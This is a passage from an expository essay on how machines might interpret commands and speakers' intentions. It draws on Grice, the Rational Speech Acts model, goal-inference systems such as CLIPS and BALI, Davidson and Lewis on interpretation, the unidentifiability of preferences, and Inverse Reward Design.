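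He grants that one could also interpret it as further news about the situation. In his game, 24 stable codes work perfectly, but in 16 of them the parts don't have separate meanings, so the same component stands for one fact beside one marker and a different fact beside the other. When simulated players reached a perfect code, its parts had separate meanings only about a third of the time. A system can therefore learn to respond correctly to both orders and statements without storing their common content in any one form.

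### Signals that do both jobs

Millikan thinks many signals, including the honeybee's dance, describe and direct at once. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books. For example, when a hen finds food, she calls, and her chicks come and eat. The call works only if there is food, so it means something like *here's food now*. Its function is to bring the chicks, so it also means something like *come here and eat*.

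She doesn't think the call is a statement and an order joined together. An animal has to combine a pure description with a goal before it can act, and it has to combine a pure directive with facts about its surroundings. Both take some reasoning, but the chick needs none because the call leads directly to the walk. Pure descriptions and pure directives are therefore the more sophisticated forms. People still use mixed ones. "No, Johnny, we don't eat peas with our fingers" tells Johnny both what the custom is and to put down the peas. Intentions are mixed too, since they guide what a person does and also let that person treat the action as settled when planning everything else.

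On this view, *there is food here* and *come and eat* are different contents, so the hen's call doesn't have a single content that could occur with either descriptive or directive force. Millikan concludes that all content has a mood or attitude, and that we get the idea of neutral content by abstraction.

### An added marker or a separate treatment

Statements and commands in human languages seem to share parts. Anyone who knows what "You will open the door" means needs to learn only one more thing to understand "Open the door", and that same thing applies to other commands. People can follow orders they have never heard before, which they couldn't do if they had to learn each command separately. This is good evidence for a common core with a marker added, at least for sentences as simple as these.

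The marker that distinguishes a command from a statement belongs to each clause, not to the whole sentence, because one sentence can contain both. Starr gives the example of someone planning a meal who says, "I'll make the chile and you make the tortillas!" The speaker can't continue with "so don't make tortillas" or "so I won't make the chile", because she has committed herself to both the statement and the command. Starr also gives a case with "or", in which two people can afford only five of the six books they have picked, and one says, "Put back *Waverly* or I'll put back *Naked Lunch*. I don't care which." Cheyenne, an Algonquian language, marks the imperative on the verb, and its speakers can join a statement to a verb with that marking. An interpreter therefore can't work out the content of a whole sentence first and then label it an order. Its rules for "and" and "or" have to combine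 clauses with different markers.

Starr argues that this rules out any account that gives sentences a content and uses a separate set of rules to determine what utterances do with it. People can nest "and" and "or" inside each other without limit, so the rules would have to work through a sentence part by part, which is what a theory of meaning is supposed to do. He instead treats both statements and commands as changes to a conversation. Commands then need no separate treatment, but truth conditions are no longer the basic notion, even for statements.

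Whether meaning is one problem depends less on the grammar of commands than on what makes a command about one action rather than another. On Millikan's account, road maps and other descriptions have to match the world for their users to succeed. This account doesn't extend to directives, whose function is to get their users to make the world match them. A theory of descriptions alone would cover "the door is open" but not "open the door".

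A single learner for both descriptions and commands is more plausible, because what someone learns about doors from descriptions also helps when she hears an order. A seed AI could even learn from descriptions that people usually open doors when told to, but that would only be another fact about people. Stenius's rule for commands is about how to react, and it can't be learned from an order, just as the seed can't get its first grasp of English from one.

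## From the words to what the speaker wanted

A machine may recognise "Bring me the blue one" as an order, try to obey it, and still bring the wrong thing. If a blue square and a blue circle are on the table, either one satisfies the words, but the speaker probably had one of them in mind. Her intention, in the sense used here, is what she wanted done, including whatever her words left out. People usually work out a speaker's intention so quickly that they don't notice doing it.

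### Grice's maxims

Paul Grice tried to explain how they do it in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). He thought that people who talk to each other are normally cooperating, and that each expects the other to follow four maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the other person needs, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe is false or have no evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
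- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Grice saw these as rules for cooperation in general. Someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects her helper to pass her four, not two or six.

A hearer can use the maxims to work out what a speaker meant but didn't say. Suppose a host tells a helper, "Bring in some of the chairs." Bringing in all of them would comply with the words, since anyone who brings in all the chairs has brought in some. But the host could just as easily have said "all the chairs", which would have been more informative if that was what she wanted. The helper concludes that she wants only some. Commands aren't true or false, so the maxim of Quality needs adjusting. The nearest equivalent is that people should ask only for what they want.

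Grice described this reasoning in prose, without specifying how confident the helper should be or what he should conclude if he has other reasons to think the host wants every chair. In 2012 Michael Frank and Noah Goodman made the reasoning quantitative with the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model.

### The Rational Speech Acts model

RSA describes a listener who reasons about a speaker, who reasons about a simpler listener. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) gives a formula for each of these three.

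The simpler listener, called the literal listener, knows only what the words mean:

L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × ⟦u⟧(s)

Here u is an utterance and s is a possible state, such as the speaker wanting the blue square. ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if the words fit that state and 0 if they don't. P(s) is the prior, the probability the listener gives s before hearing anything. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

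The speaker chooses words by how likely they are to lead the literal listener to the right state:

S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × (log L₀(s | u) − C(u)))

C(u) is the cost of the utterance, which might be its length. α sets how reliably the speaker picks the best option. If α is 1 and all the words have the same cost, she chooses each word with probability proportional to L₀(s | u).

The pragmatic listener then works backwards from the words to the state that probably led the speaker to choose them:

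L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s)

Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on the table, and the speaker can complete "Bring me the … one" with "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each blue object a probability of 1/2.

If the speaker wants the blue square, "blue" and "square" each give her a 1/2 chance of getting it from the literal listener, so she says "blue" with probability 1/2. If she wants the blue circle, "blue" again gives her a 1/2 chance, but "circle" is certain to work. She therefore says "circle" twice as often as "blue", which means she says "blue" with probability 1/3. With equal priors, a pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares 1/2 with 1/3 and gives the square a probability of 0.6. This calculation quantifies Grice's reasoning about the chairs, that if she had wanted the circle, she would probably have said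 "circle".

Suppose the hearer has watched the speaker collect circles all morning, and already assigns a probability of 0.7 to her wanting the circle and 0.3 to her wanting the square. The literal listener stays the same. The circle scores 0.7 × 1/3 ≈ 0.23 and the square scores 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.15. Dividing each score by their sum gives the circle a probability of 0.61.

| Object wanted | Literal listener hears "blue" | Speaker says "blue" | Pragmatic listener, equal priors | Pragmatic listener, circle favoured |
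|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Blue circle | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Green square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The word "blue" is still evidence for the square, since it lowers the circle's probability from 0.7 to 0.61, but it is too weak to outweigh what the hearer already believed. Interpretation depends partly on the hearer's prior over what the speaker wants, so two hearers who know the same English can bring different objects and both be reasoning correctly.

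The result also depends on what the hearer assumes about the speaker. If α is 2 instead of 1, meaning she chooses her words more carefully, the hearer narrowly favors the square, with probability 0.52, despite initially expecting a circle. If she doesn't know the word "circle", "blue" is the only word she can use for the blue circle, and with equal priors the hearer gives the circle a probability of 2/3. According to Scontras and colleagues, researchers have no good independent way to set α and no settled method for deciding which alternative utterances to include.

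In the burning building example, the firefighter relies entirely on his prior to conclude that the speaker wants her mother out alive. Suppose he considers two things she might want, that her mother comes out alive or that she comes out dead, and three things she could have shouted: "get her out", "get her out alive" and "get her out dead". She would have been equally likely to shout "get her out" whichever she wanted, so hearing it doesn't change what he already believed from knowing about people.

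Scontras and colleagues show that, when the literal listener gives every state the same prior, the speaker's formula is a product of three factors: whether the utterance is true, how few states it fits, and how easy it is to say. They match these with Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner. The maxim of Relation has no factor in this basic version. In the example, whoever set up the problem settled relevance in advance by listing three objects and ignoring everything else the speaker might have wanted.

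Basic RSA also can't reach an interpretation that the literal meaning excludes. As *(RSA)^2* (2025) points out, if the literal listener gives a state zero probability, so does the pragmatic listener. Greenawalt's basketball coach told her players not to shoot, and she may have meant that they shouldn't take difficult shots. But if the literal meaning of "don't shoot" rules out every shot, the model can't reach that reading. *(RSA)^2* handles figurative language by having the listener also reason about whether the speaker is using a rhetorical strategy such as irony. The coach wasn't being ironic, though, so the model would need a further addition to handle her instruction. Greenawalt mentions a simple one, the coach's past guidance. If the coach had already made clear that "don't shoot" allows very easy shots, a player who takes one is carrying out the instruction.

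### Watching what the speaker does

Speakers usually act as well as talk, and their actions are also evidence of what they want. If someone carrying two heavy boxes says "Can you hold that door?", she means the door she is walking towards. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a system that combines evidence from a speaker's words and actions.

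CLIPS assumes that the person has a goal, makes a plan for both herself and her assistant, acts on her part of it, and sometimes says a piece of the plan aloud. It then works backwards, scoring each candidate plan:

P(plan | actions, words) ∝ P(plan) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

For each possible plan, a planning program estimates how likely someone with that plan would be to act as the speaker did, and a language model estimates how likely they would be to say what the speaker said. The assistant adds up the scores of all the plans that lead to a goal to get the probability of that goal. It then takes the action with the lowest expected cost, given those probabilities.

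The researchers tested CLIPS on puzzles in which a person tries to reach one of four gems behind locked doors, and each door needs a key of the same colour. In one puzzle she asks for "the red key" when there are three, and CLIPS picks the one that opens the route she has started on. In another she asks for one red key but needs two, so CLIPS fetches both. In a third she asks for a red door to be open when there are two, and CLIPS chooses the one that leads to both gems she might want, so it can help her without identifying which one she is after.

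On average, CLIPS gave the correct gem a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for human participants. It gave that gem 0.55 using only the words and 0.31 using only the actions, little better than the 0.25 it would get by treating all four gems as equally likely. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that can look at pictures, gave it 0.29. That score is weak evidence about today's models, and GPT-4V saw only the last frame of an animation that people watched in full. The comparison between words and actions is more informative, though the researchers deliberately included puzzles in which one or the other wasn't enough on its own.

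An assistant that learns this way can draw the wrong conclusion from its own behaviour. If it has been standing still and assumes that both parties are already following the plan, it may infer that the person wants something that requires no help. CLIPS avoids this by taking only the person's actions as evidence of her goal.

It also starts from a complete list of possible goals and gives each the same prior probability. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that this stops working when there are too many goals, plans and commands to go through one by one. People don't seem to go through a list. When a friend gets up and walks to the kitchen, we think of tea or a snack without first ruling out the other things people do there.

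A second 2024 paper, *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues), models how a few plausible goals might come to mind. Participants watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed which English word she was spelling. The blocks in each round could spell between about 150 and 800 words. The model generates words that would complete the letters already stacked and drops any that would make her moves irrational. If she puts *i* on top of *n* and *k*, "pink" is a natural guess. But if she then puts *t* on top of the *p* block, she would have to take it off again to spell "pink", so the model drops that word.

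This model matched people's guesses somewhat better than one that considered every possible word from the start. On a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, it scored between 0.33 and 0.36, compared with 0.31 for the other model. The differences are small, but the model also resembled the participants in holding on to wrong guesses that the first few moves had suggested.

Later systems use language models to suggest possible goals. The program in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) uses one to add and remove goals as a conversation goes on, and *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) also keeps a set of goals in ordinary English, each with a probability. BALI, the system in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), also uses the person's actions as it helps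 them cook. If someone says she wants a quick Italian dinner and puts water on to boil, the language model might propose pasta and rice dishes, and BALI revises the proposals after each step.

In 967 simulated cooking sessions, BALI's first guess at the recipe was right 57.5% of the time when it asked no questions, hardly better than a small language model working alone (56.4%) or the earlier program that used only dialogue (56.7%). But BALI took only about 5 unnecessary steps per session, while each of the others took about 13. Most of the improvement in its guesses came from asking the person questions. When BALI could do so, it asked about two per session, and its first guess was right between 75% and 79% of the time, depending on the language model.

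*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that has to build a structure with a person when each has seen only one side of the design. For every design the person might have been shown, a language model predicts what she would do next, and the robot compares these predictions with her actual moves to infer which design she was shown. The pairs finished in fewer steps than they did without this inference, and people trusted the robot more. Only five people took part, all graduate students, so this is weak evidence about how the method would work elsewhere.

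### Does the answer follow the intention or the wording?

Most people type their instructions to a language model, so the model receives only text. They also phrase the same request in very different ways. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) measured how much a model's answers depend on what people want and how much they depend on the wording.

The researchers used 24 estimation tasks in areas such as transport, health and personal finance. Each task was a template with details to fill in, such as a person's income in a question about tax. They filled in each template in 12 ways and counted each as a different intent. To get 10 wordings of each task, they had a language model translate the English through a series of other languages and back. Five models then answered each version 25 times each.

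The researchers divided the variation in the answers into three shares, due to changes in intent, changes in wording, and differences among answers to an identical prompt. These add up to 100%. If a model always answered 10 to every wording of one question and 20 to every wording of another, the intent share would be 100%.

For the two smallest models, versions of Meta's LLaMA with 3 and 8 billion adjustable values, intent explained about 20% of the variation, and most of the rest was unexplained. For the three larger models, intent explained about 50%, but these models were also more sensitive to wording. A Gemma model from Google with 12 billion values did about as well as a LLaMA model with 70 billion, which suggests that training matters as well as size. All five are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, and estimating quantities is only a small part of what people ask for.

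A more basic limitation is that the measure tests only whether answers are consistent. Kunievsky and Evans deliberately leave out whether they are right. A machine that always brought the square when asked for the circle, and the circle when asked for the square, would get a perfect score. Its response would change whenever people wanted something different and never when only the wording changed. High scores are necessary for understanding what someone wants, but far from sufficient. The researchers also define intent in an unusual way. They treat "Will a fair coin land heads or tails?" and a question about whether a random number is positive as having the same intent if both call for an even split between the answers 1 and 0.

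### When to ask

A hearer who can't tell which blue object the speaker wants can simply ask. BALI decides whether to do so by measuring its uncertainty about the goal, using entropy:

H = −Σ p(g) × log p(g)

Entropy is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all the goals are equally likely. BALI asks a question when the entropy, H, is above a threshold that reflects how disruptive an interruption would be. The threshold is high just after the last question and then falls, and it is also higher when there are more plausible goals. BALI chooses a question by estimating how much each possible question would reduce the entropy. If the person might be making either porridge or a parfait, "Warm or chilled?" is a good question because each answer rules out one of them.

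In the example of the blue objects with equal priors, the pragmatic listener assigned probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two options, so asking makes sense. A firefighter who is 99.9% sure that the speaker wants her mother alive has an entropy of about 0.01 bits, and he would be right not to stop and ask. But BALI's rule doesn't depend on how bad a mistake would be, so it treats a 1% chance of making the wrong sauce the same as a 1% chance of deleting a hospital's records.

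Coding agents, which are language models that run commands on a computer, seem to have a similar blind spot. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five set-ups, using Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, on 69 families of tasks in running and maintaining software. The researchers varied how clear the instruction was, how well it identified its target and how much damage an action could do, while keeping the safe action the same. Agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear. Signs that a mistake would do more damage only weakly affected what they did.

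Asking also requires the machine to notice that something is unclear. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an article about machines that carry out limited orders, lists the ability to check with the user as an advantage of such machines, provided they have identified the ambiguity. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) separates three ways research agents respond to vague requests: asking a question, stating an assumption and going ahead, or answering as if nothing were missing. Stating an assumption can be quite helpful if a person reads it before acting on the answer, but much less so if the agent has already acted on it, for example by deleting a file.

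A machine could get a perfect record on vague instructions by asking about everything, so researchers also have to count unnecessary questions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to decide when to ask. In one test, it asked about 85.6% of the vague instructions, and it was right about whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including clear instructions. Other methods that asked questions at similar rates differed a good deal in how well they judged when a question was needed.

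Some questions are also more useful than others. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from the instructions for long tasks, gives the agent a simulated user to consult, and measures how much each question improves the result. It is designed to compare models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on both the usefulness of their questions and how often they ask. *AM-Bench* (2026) removes information from 48 tasks and found uneven opportunities to make up for the gaps by asking. The harness, the software that gives the model its tools and information, also mattered. The same change to the harness could help one model and make another less successful, so how an agent copes with incomplete instructions doesn't depend only on its language model.

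### Who writes the list

Tests made by removing information from a complete instruction always have a correct answer, because somebody wrote it down first. RSA similarly assumes that the speaker has one of the wants on a list given to the listener. Its three formulas determine how to distribute probability over the list, but not what should be on it.

In RSA, the researcher supplies the list. Scontras and colleagues describe a model of exaggeration that needed a list of prices someone might have paid, so its creators chose a range that seemed reasonable for the conversation. Other researchers have asked experimental participants for suggestions. CLIPS has a fixed set of goals, and the model that guessed words from blocks used an English dictionary. The robot arm can work out every design compatible with its own view. None of these methods would give a household robot a list of everything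 a person might want in her kitchen.

A model may be unable to correct an omission from its list of possible goals, because a goal with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Suppose someone takes dried pasta out of the cupboard because her daughter is going to string it into a necklace. A robot that considers only recipes will become more confident about some pasta dish, and it may ask whether she wants red or white sauce. By BALI's measure this could be an excellent question, since the answer would greatly reduce the uncertainty among the goals on the list.

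A language model makes this less likely, because it can suggest new goals when the old ones stop fitting, including unusual ones that people have written about, such as making a pasta necklace. Researchers then don't have to list the goals themselves, but they depend on what the model learned about what people want. The program in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* removes goals it classifies as unlikely, and also those it classifies as undesirable or unsafe. Removing undesirable or unsafe goals may be sensible, but it goes beyond inference, because the speaker may still have them.

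Even a complete list may not contain the answer, because the speaker may not have decided. The coach who said "don't shoot" may never have thought about a player standing alone under the basket, in which case she had no intention about easy shots for the player to discover. The player could ask what the coach would have said, what a reasonable person would take the instruction to mean, or what would be best for the team. Greenawalt thinks that all of these can matter, and that none of them always determines what counts as carrying out an instruction faithfully.

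## Whether understanding a command requires knowing what people value

A hospital manager might tell an AI to send home every patient who is well enough to leave. The AI has everyone's temperature and blood results but no measurement of "well enough", which depends partly on how much pain and risk people think it reasonable to put up with at home. Bensinger suggested, in the third of his seven points, that many human concepts may be like this, and that a machine would need to understand human values in some detail before it could apply them reliably. If so, route A (teaching the AI meaning and then telling it to satisfy our preferences) would include all the work of route B (teaching it to find out our preferences directly).

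Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give beauty, humour and health as examples. They also point out that to apply the word "helpful", someone has to estimate what the other person was trying to achieve and then judge whether the action served that goal. A machine that couldn't work out what people want therefore couldn't fully understand the order "be helpful".

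"Open the door" contains no thick concepts, so this argument doesn't apply to it. Davidson and Lewis argue more generally that working out what a stranger's words mean also involves working out what she believes and wants.

### The circle of belief, desire and meaning

Davidson imagined an interpreter who starts with no knowledge of a speaker's language or of her mind, a situation he called radical interpretation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out the difficulty with a speaker who says "Es regnet" while it is raining:

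1. The interpreter can see that she accepts the sentence as true, without knowing what it means.
2. She accepts it partly because of what it means in her language and partly because of what she believes about the weather.
3. If the interpreter knew what she believed, he could infer what the sentence means. If he knew what it means, he could infer what she believes.
4. He knows neither. So far, she might mean that the sun is shining and wrongly believe that it is.

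Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is rational and that her beliefs and desires are broadly like his own, unless attributing a mistake to her would make better sense of what she does. If she says "Es regnet" while standing in the rain, she presumably believes that it's raining, and the sentence presumably means that it is. He can test this guess on other days, and work out what each word means from other sentences that contain it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into coherence and correspondence. Roughly, coherence means that the speaker's beliefs should fit together, and correspondence means that they should respond to the same features of the world as the interpreter's.

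Interpreting a command involves working out what the speaker wants, as well as what she believes and what her words mean. Suppose she buttons her coat and says "Schirm, bitte." A hearer who knows that she expects rain and wants to stay dry can guess that she is asking for an umbrella. One who knows the word and knows that she wants to stay dry can infer that she expects rain. One who knows the word and knows that she expects rain can infer that she wants to stay dry. Knowing any two of meaning, belief and desire helps the hearer work out the third, but a radical interpreter begins with none of them. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson compared this problem with decision theory, where inferring people's beliefs from their choices depends on knowing their desires, and vice versa. Someone who turns down a bet may think she would lose, or she may not care about the prize.

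The principle of charity can allow more than one interpretation. If someone calls emeralds "blue", the interpreter can take her to mean *green* and be right about emeralds, or to mean *blue* and be wrong about them. Davidson thought either would do, as long as the interpreter used it consistently. This ambiguity seems tolerable for a machine that takes orders. Suppose an emerald and a sapphire are on the table, the speaker never calls sapphires "blue", and she asks for "the blue one". She wants the emerald because it is green on the first interpretation, and because she thinks it is blue on the second, so the machine should hand it to her in either case.

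### Lewis's six constraints

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) gave his interpreter much more information. The interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what would have caused him to behave differently, but nothing about what Karl believes, wants or means. Lewis asked what would make one account of Karl's mind and language correct. He proposed six principles taken from common sense about people.

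| Principle | What the account of Karl should satisfy |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and wants roughly what we would, given his evidence and training |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way his body moves |
| Truthfulness | He and the people he talks to try to utter a sentence only when it is true, and expect this of each other |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of all his sentences |
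| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

The first two principles concern values directly. Lewis's improved version of Charity assumes that we and Karl share a set of basic values, which would produce our desires if combined with our beliefs and Karl's desires if combined with his. A machine that followed this principle would therefore need to know something about our basic values before it could interpret Karl, which is very close to what Bensinger suspected.

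Lewis's preferred order of work also supports Bensinger. The interpreter first works out all of Karl's beliefs and desires from his behaviour, treating speech as just another bodily movement, and only then assigns meanings to his words. Lewis contrasted this with a method based on Davidson's work, which starts from the sentences that Karl accepts. He thought that method relied too heavily on language and neglected what Karl's other actions show about his beliefs. If neither order worked, the interpreter could instead try to work out beliefs, desires and meanings all at once.

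But Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the facts about Karl's mind, not how anyone should find out about Karl, and he called the order of work a side issue. A child can presumably learn the word "milk" without first working out all her mother's desires. Lewis's argument is better evidence that the correct meanings depend on desires than that a machine has to learn the desires first.

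If Davidson and Lewis are right, meaning has a kind of unity that comes from one joint inference and doesn't require a single code. Karl's brain could store beliefs in one format and desires in another, and the six principles would still apply, since none of them mentions a format. Bensinger's third point is therefore in some tension with his second, that meaning may be ten thousand separate problems. The more tightly a single set of constraints ties meaning to preference, the less meaning looks like many problems, although the one that remains is large.

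### The tea-drinker who might want coffee

Programmers on route B who hope to leave language aside can't work out preferences from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Economists often treat what people choose as evidence of what they prefer. But to explain what a person does, a machine needs both a reward function, which gives a number to how good each action is for that person, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Neither can be observed directly.

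In the smallest case, someone who can have either tea or coffee always takes tea. At least three accounts fit.

| Account | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational tea-lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the more valuable drink |
| Perfectly irrational coffee-lover | 0 | 1 | Takes the less valuable drink |
| Person who likes nothing | 0 | 0 | Takes tea regardless |

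A machine using the second account would bring coffee, and years of watching this person might not reveal the mistake. If she also chose coffee over water, the account could be revised to make her an irrational water-lover who puts coffee second. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

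Allowing for occasional lapses doesn't help. Programs that learn preferences often assume that people choose option c with a probability that grows with its value U(c):

P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

A larger β means a more reliable chooser. The tea-lover with a β of 1 and the coffee-lover in the table with a β of −1 both take tea about 73% of the time, because reversing both β and the preference leaves the probabilities unchanged. Programmers normally require β to be positive, which is a sensible assumption about people, but the machine didn't learn it from the choices.

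A machine that makes no such assumption can do very badly. If it always brings tea, it may be wrong every time. If it tosses a coin, it loses half a point on average whether the person likes tea or coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann drew on an earlier theorem to show more generally that, whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour will be at least half the largest possible loss.

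When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning the rational tea-lover into the irrational coffee-lover takes only two minus signs, one to reverse what she likes and one to reverse how she chooses, so the two programs are about the same length. The account on which she likes nothing is even simpler, because it contains almost nothing beyond the information that every account needs to reproduce her behaviour.

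A realistic account also has to distinguish what people want from their mistakes. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To recover what someone really thought the chocolate was worth, an account would have to include the size of this distortion, and of hundreds of others. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the wrong accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann present this conclusion as a conjecture, because proving it would require a formal definition of a realistic account, which would probably solve much of the problem already. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the correct account was the shortest.

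Asking the person which drink she prefers doesn't settle it, because her answer is also behaviour. A perfectly irrational coffee-lover would say "tea", the answer least likely to get her coffee. To learn from what she says, the machine has to assume that people generally ask for things they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that people must share some of them, since we often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes. Lewis's Rationalization Principle is a good candidate for one, because it rules out the irrational coffee-lover. A brain scan might also help, but someone would first have to decide which brain activity counts as liking coffee.

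Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more specific assumption, resource rationality, which says that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. Many apparent mistakes would then result from useful shortcuts. Someone who walks her usual route and finds a road closed may have saved herself the trouble of planning. The irrational coffee-lover saves no effort, because finding the worst drink takes as much thought as finding the best. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered explaining biases this way. They thought it would be extremely difficult in practice, and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. Even if the approach works, it doesn't refute the theorem, because programmers still have to supply the assumption.

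The theorem is a bigger problem for route B than for someone giving a simple order. If the tea-drinker says "Bring me tea", a machine that brings tea has obeyed her, even if she secretly loves coffee. But route A ends with the order "Satisfy my preferences", and the machine has to choose between the three accounts to carry it out.

### A stated objective as evidence

A machine may be able to act safely on an order without knowing everything the speaker values, if it can tell which parts of the order to distrust. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for doing this with objectives that a designer writes in code. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a pot of gold quickly and to stay off the grass where it can. She has only grass and dirt in mind, so her objective contains nothing useful about lava. If there is lava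 on the direct route, a robot that takes her objective literally may drive into it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat what Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. They assume that a designer tends to choose an objective that produces good behaviour in the environment she had in mind, which they call the training environment:

P(stated | true) ∝ exp(β × V(stated, true))

V(stated, true) is how well the robot would do in the training environment, as measured by the true objective, if it pursued the stated one. β is how good the designer is at choosing objectives. The robot then works backwards:

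P(true | stated) ∝ P(true) × P(stated | true)

The researchers compare this to how a listener works out what a speaker meant from the words she chose, as in the Rational Speech Acts model.

In an invented example, the training environment has two paths to the gold. One takes six steps over dirt, and the other takes four steps, two of them over grass. The robot loses 1 point per step. Alice can write an objective that avoids grass or one that ignores it. If she dislikes grass enough to subtract another 2 points for each step on it, the dirt path loses 6 points and the grass path loses 8, so with β at 1 she writes the objective that avoids grass about 88% of the time. If she doesn't mind grass, the grass path loses only 4 points, and she writes the objective that avoids grass about 12% of the time. A robot that initially treats both preferences as equally likely and receives the objective that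 avoids grass can conclude with 88% confidence that Alice dislikes grass.

The same reasoning gives no answer about lava, because the training environment contains none. The robot would take the same path there whether Alice's objective penalised lava, rewarded it or ignored it. All three would have served her purposes equally well, so the robot can't infer anything about lava from her choice. It is therefore right to be uncertain about lava, though it has reason to trust her about grass.

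The robot still has to act on that uncertainty. If lava could be worth 10 points or −10 with equal probability, its average value is 0, and a robot that went by the average would cross it to save a step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot sample several plausible objectives and choose the route that did best under the worst of them. In their simulations, lava covered 5% of the test map, and this cautious robot reliably avoided it when each kind of ground had its own label. It also did better than a literal robot when it had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no concept of lava. Both robots did much worse when the designer relied on a program that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the program was fairly likely to mistake at least one square of lava for the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make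 because it reasoned from routes planned on squares the program had already sorted. It had to find an objective that matched those routes and also work out how uncertain to be about that objective.

The method would probably have helped the user of the Outcome Pump. The user entered the mother's distance from the centre of the building, presumably with ordinary rescues in mind. In those rescues she ends up both far away and alive, so the stated objective leaves open whether the user cares about distance, survival or both. A cautious machine would avoid the explosion because it does terribly on survival, even without knowing which of these the user had in mind. But the machine would need to have included survival as a possible objective, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method fails if none of the candidates is close to the true objective.

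Caution also has a drawback, because the robot avoids every novelty, including good ones such as a pot of gold that nobody mentioned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would have to ask designers follow-up questions. Designers can also give more evidence at the start. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method in which the designer writes a separate objective for each of several environments, and the machine treats them all as evidence about a single true objective. The designer of a self-driving car could write one objective for clear weather and another for rain, instead of finding one that works for both.

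### Orders from strangers

People often understand and follow orders from strangers without knowing what those strangers value. A taxi driver who hears "the station, please" can take the passenger there without asking about her politics, her religion or how she feels about her family.

He does know, however, that passengers in general want to arrive safely, with their luggage, and without a long detour. Lewis came to see interpretation in a similar way. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) withdrew the idea that one should interpret Karl in isolation and proposed looking for the best interpretation of Karl's kind, such as human beings. He compared Karl to a mass-produced pocket calculator. Engineers know which internal state stores a certain number in that model, and the state still stores that number in a faulty calculator where it no longer has its usual effects. If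 interpretation works like this, a machine could learn about human desires once and apply the result to strangers, with adjustments for individuals. This would take far less work than studying everyone separately, but the machine would still need to know what people want.

A firefighter, by contrast, doesn't rely only on what the speaker wants. If he learned that the woman outside wanted her mother dead, he would still try to bring the mother out alive, because he follows the standards of his job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly think that an AI system with a limited task should follow standards suited to that task, and that a general assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. On this view, a machine could interpret many commands without a theory of the speaker's preferences, but it would have to understand the standards,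 which contain words like "safe" and "fair" that are as thick as "well enough".

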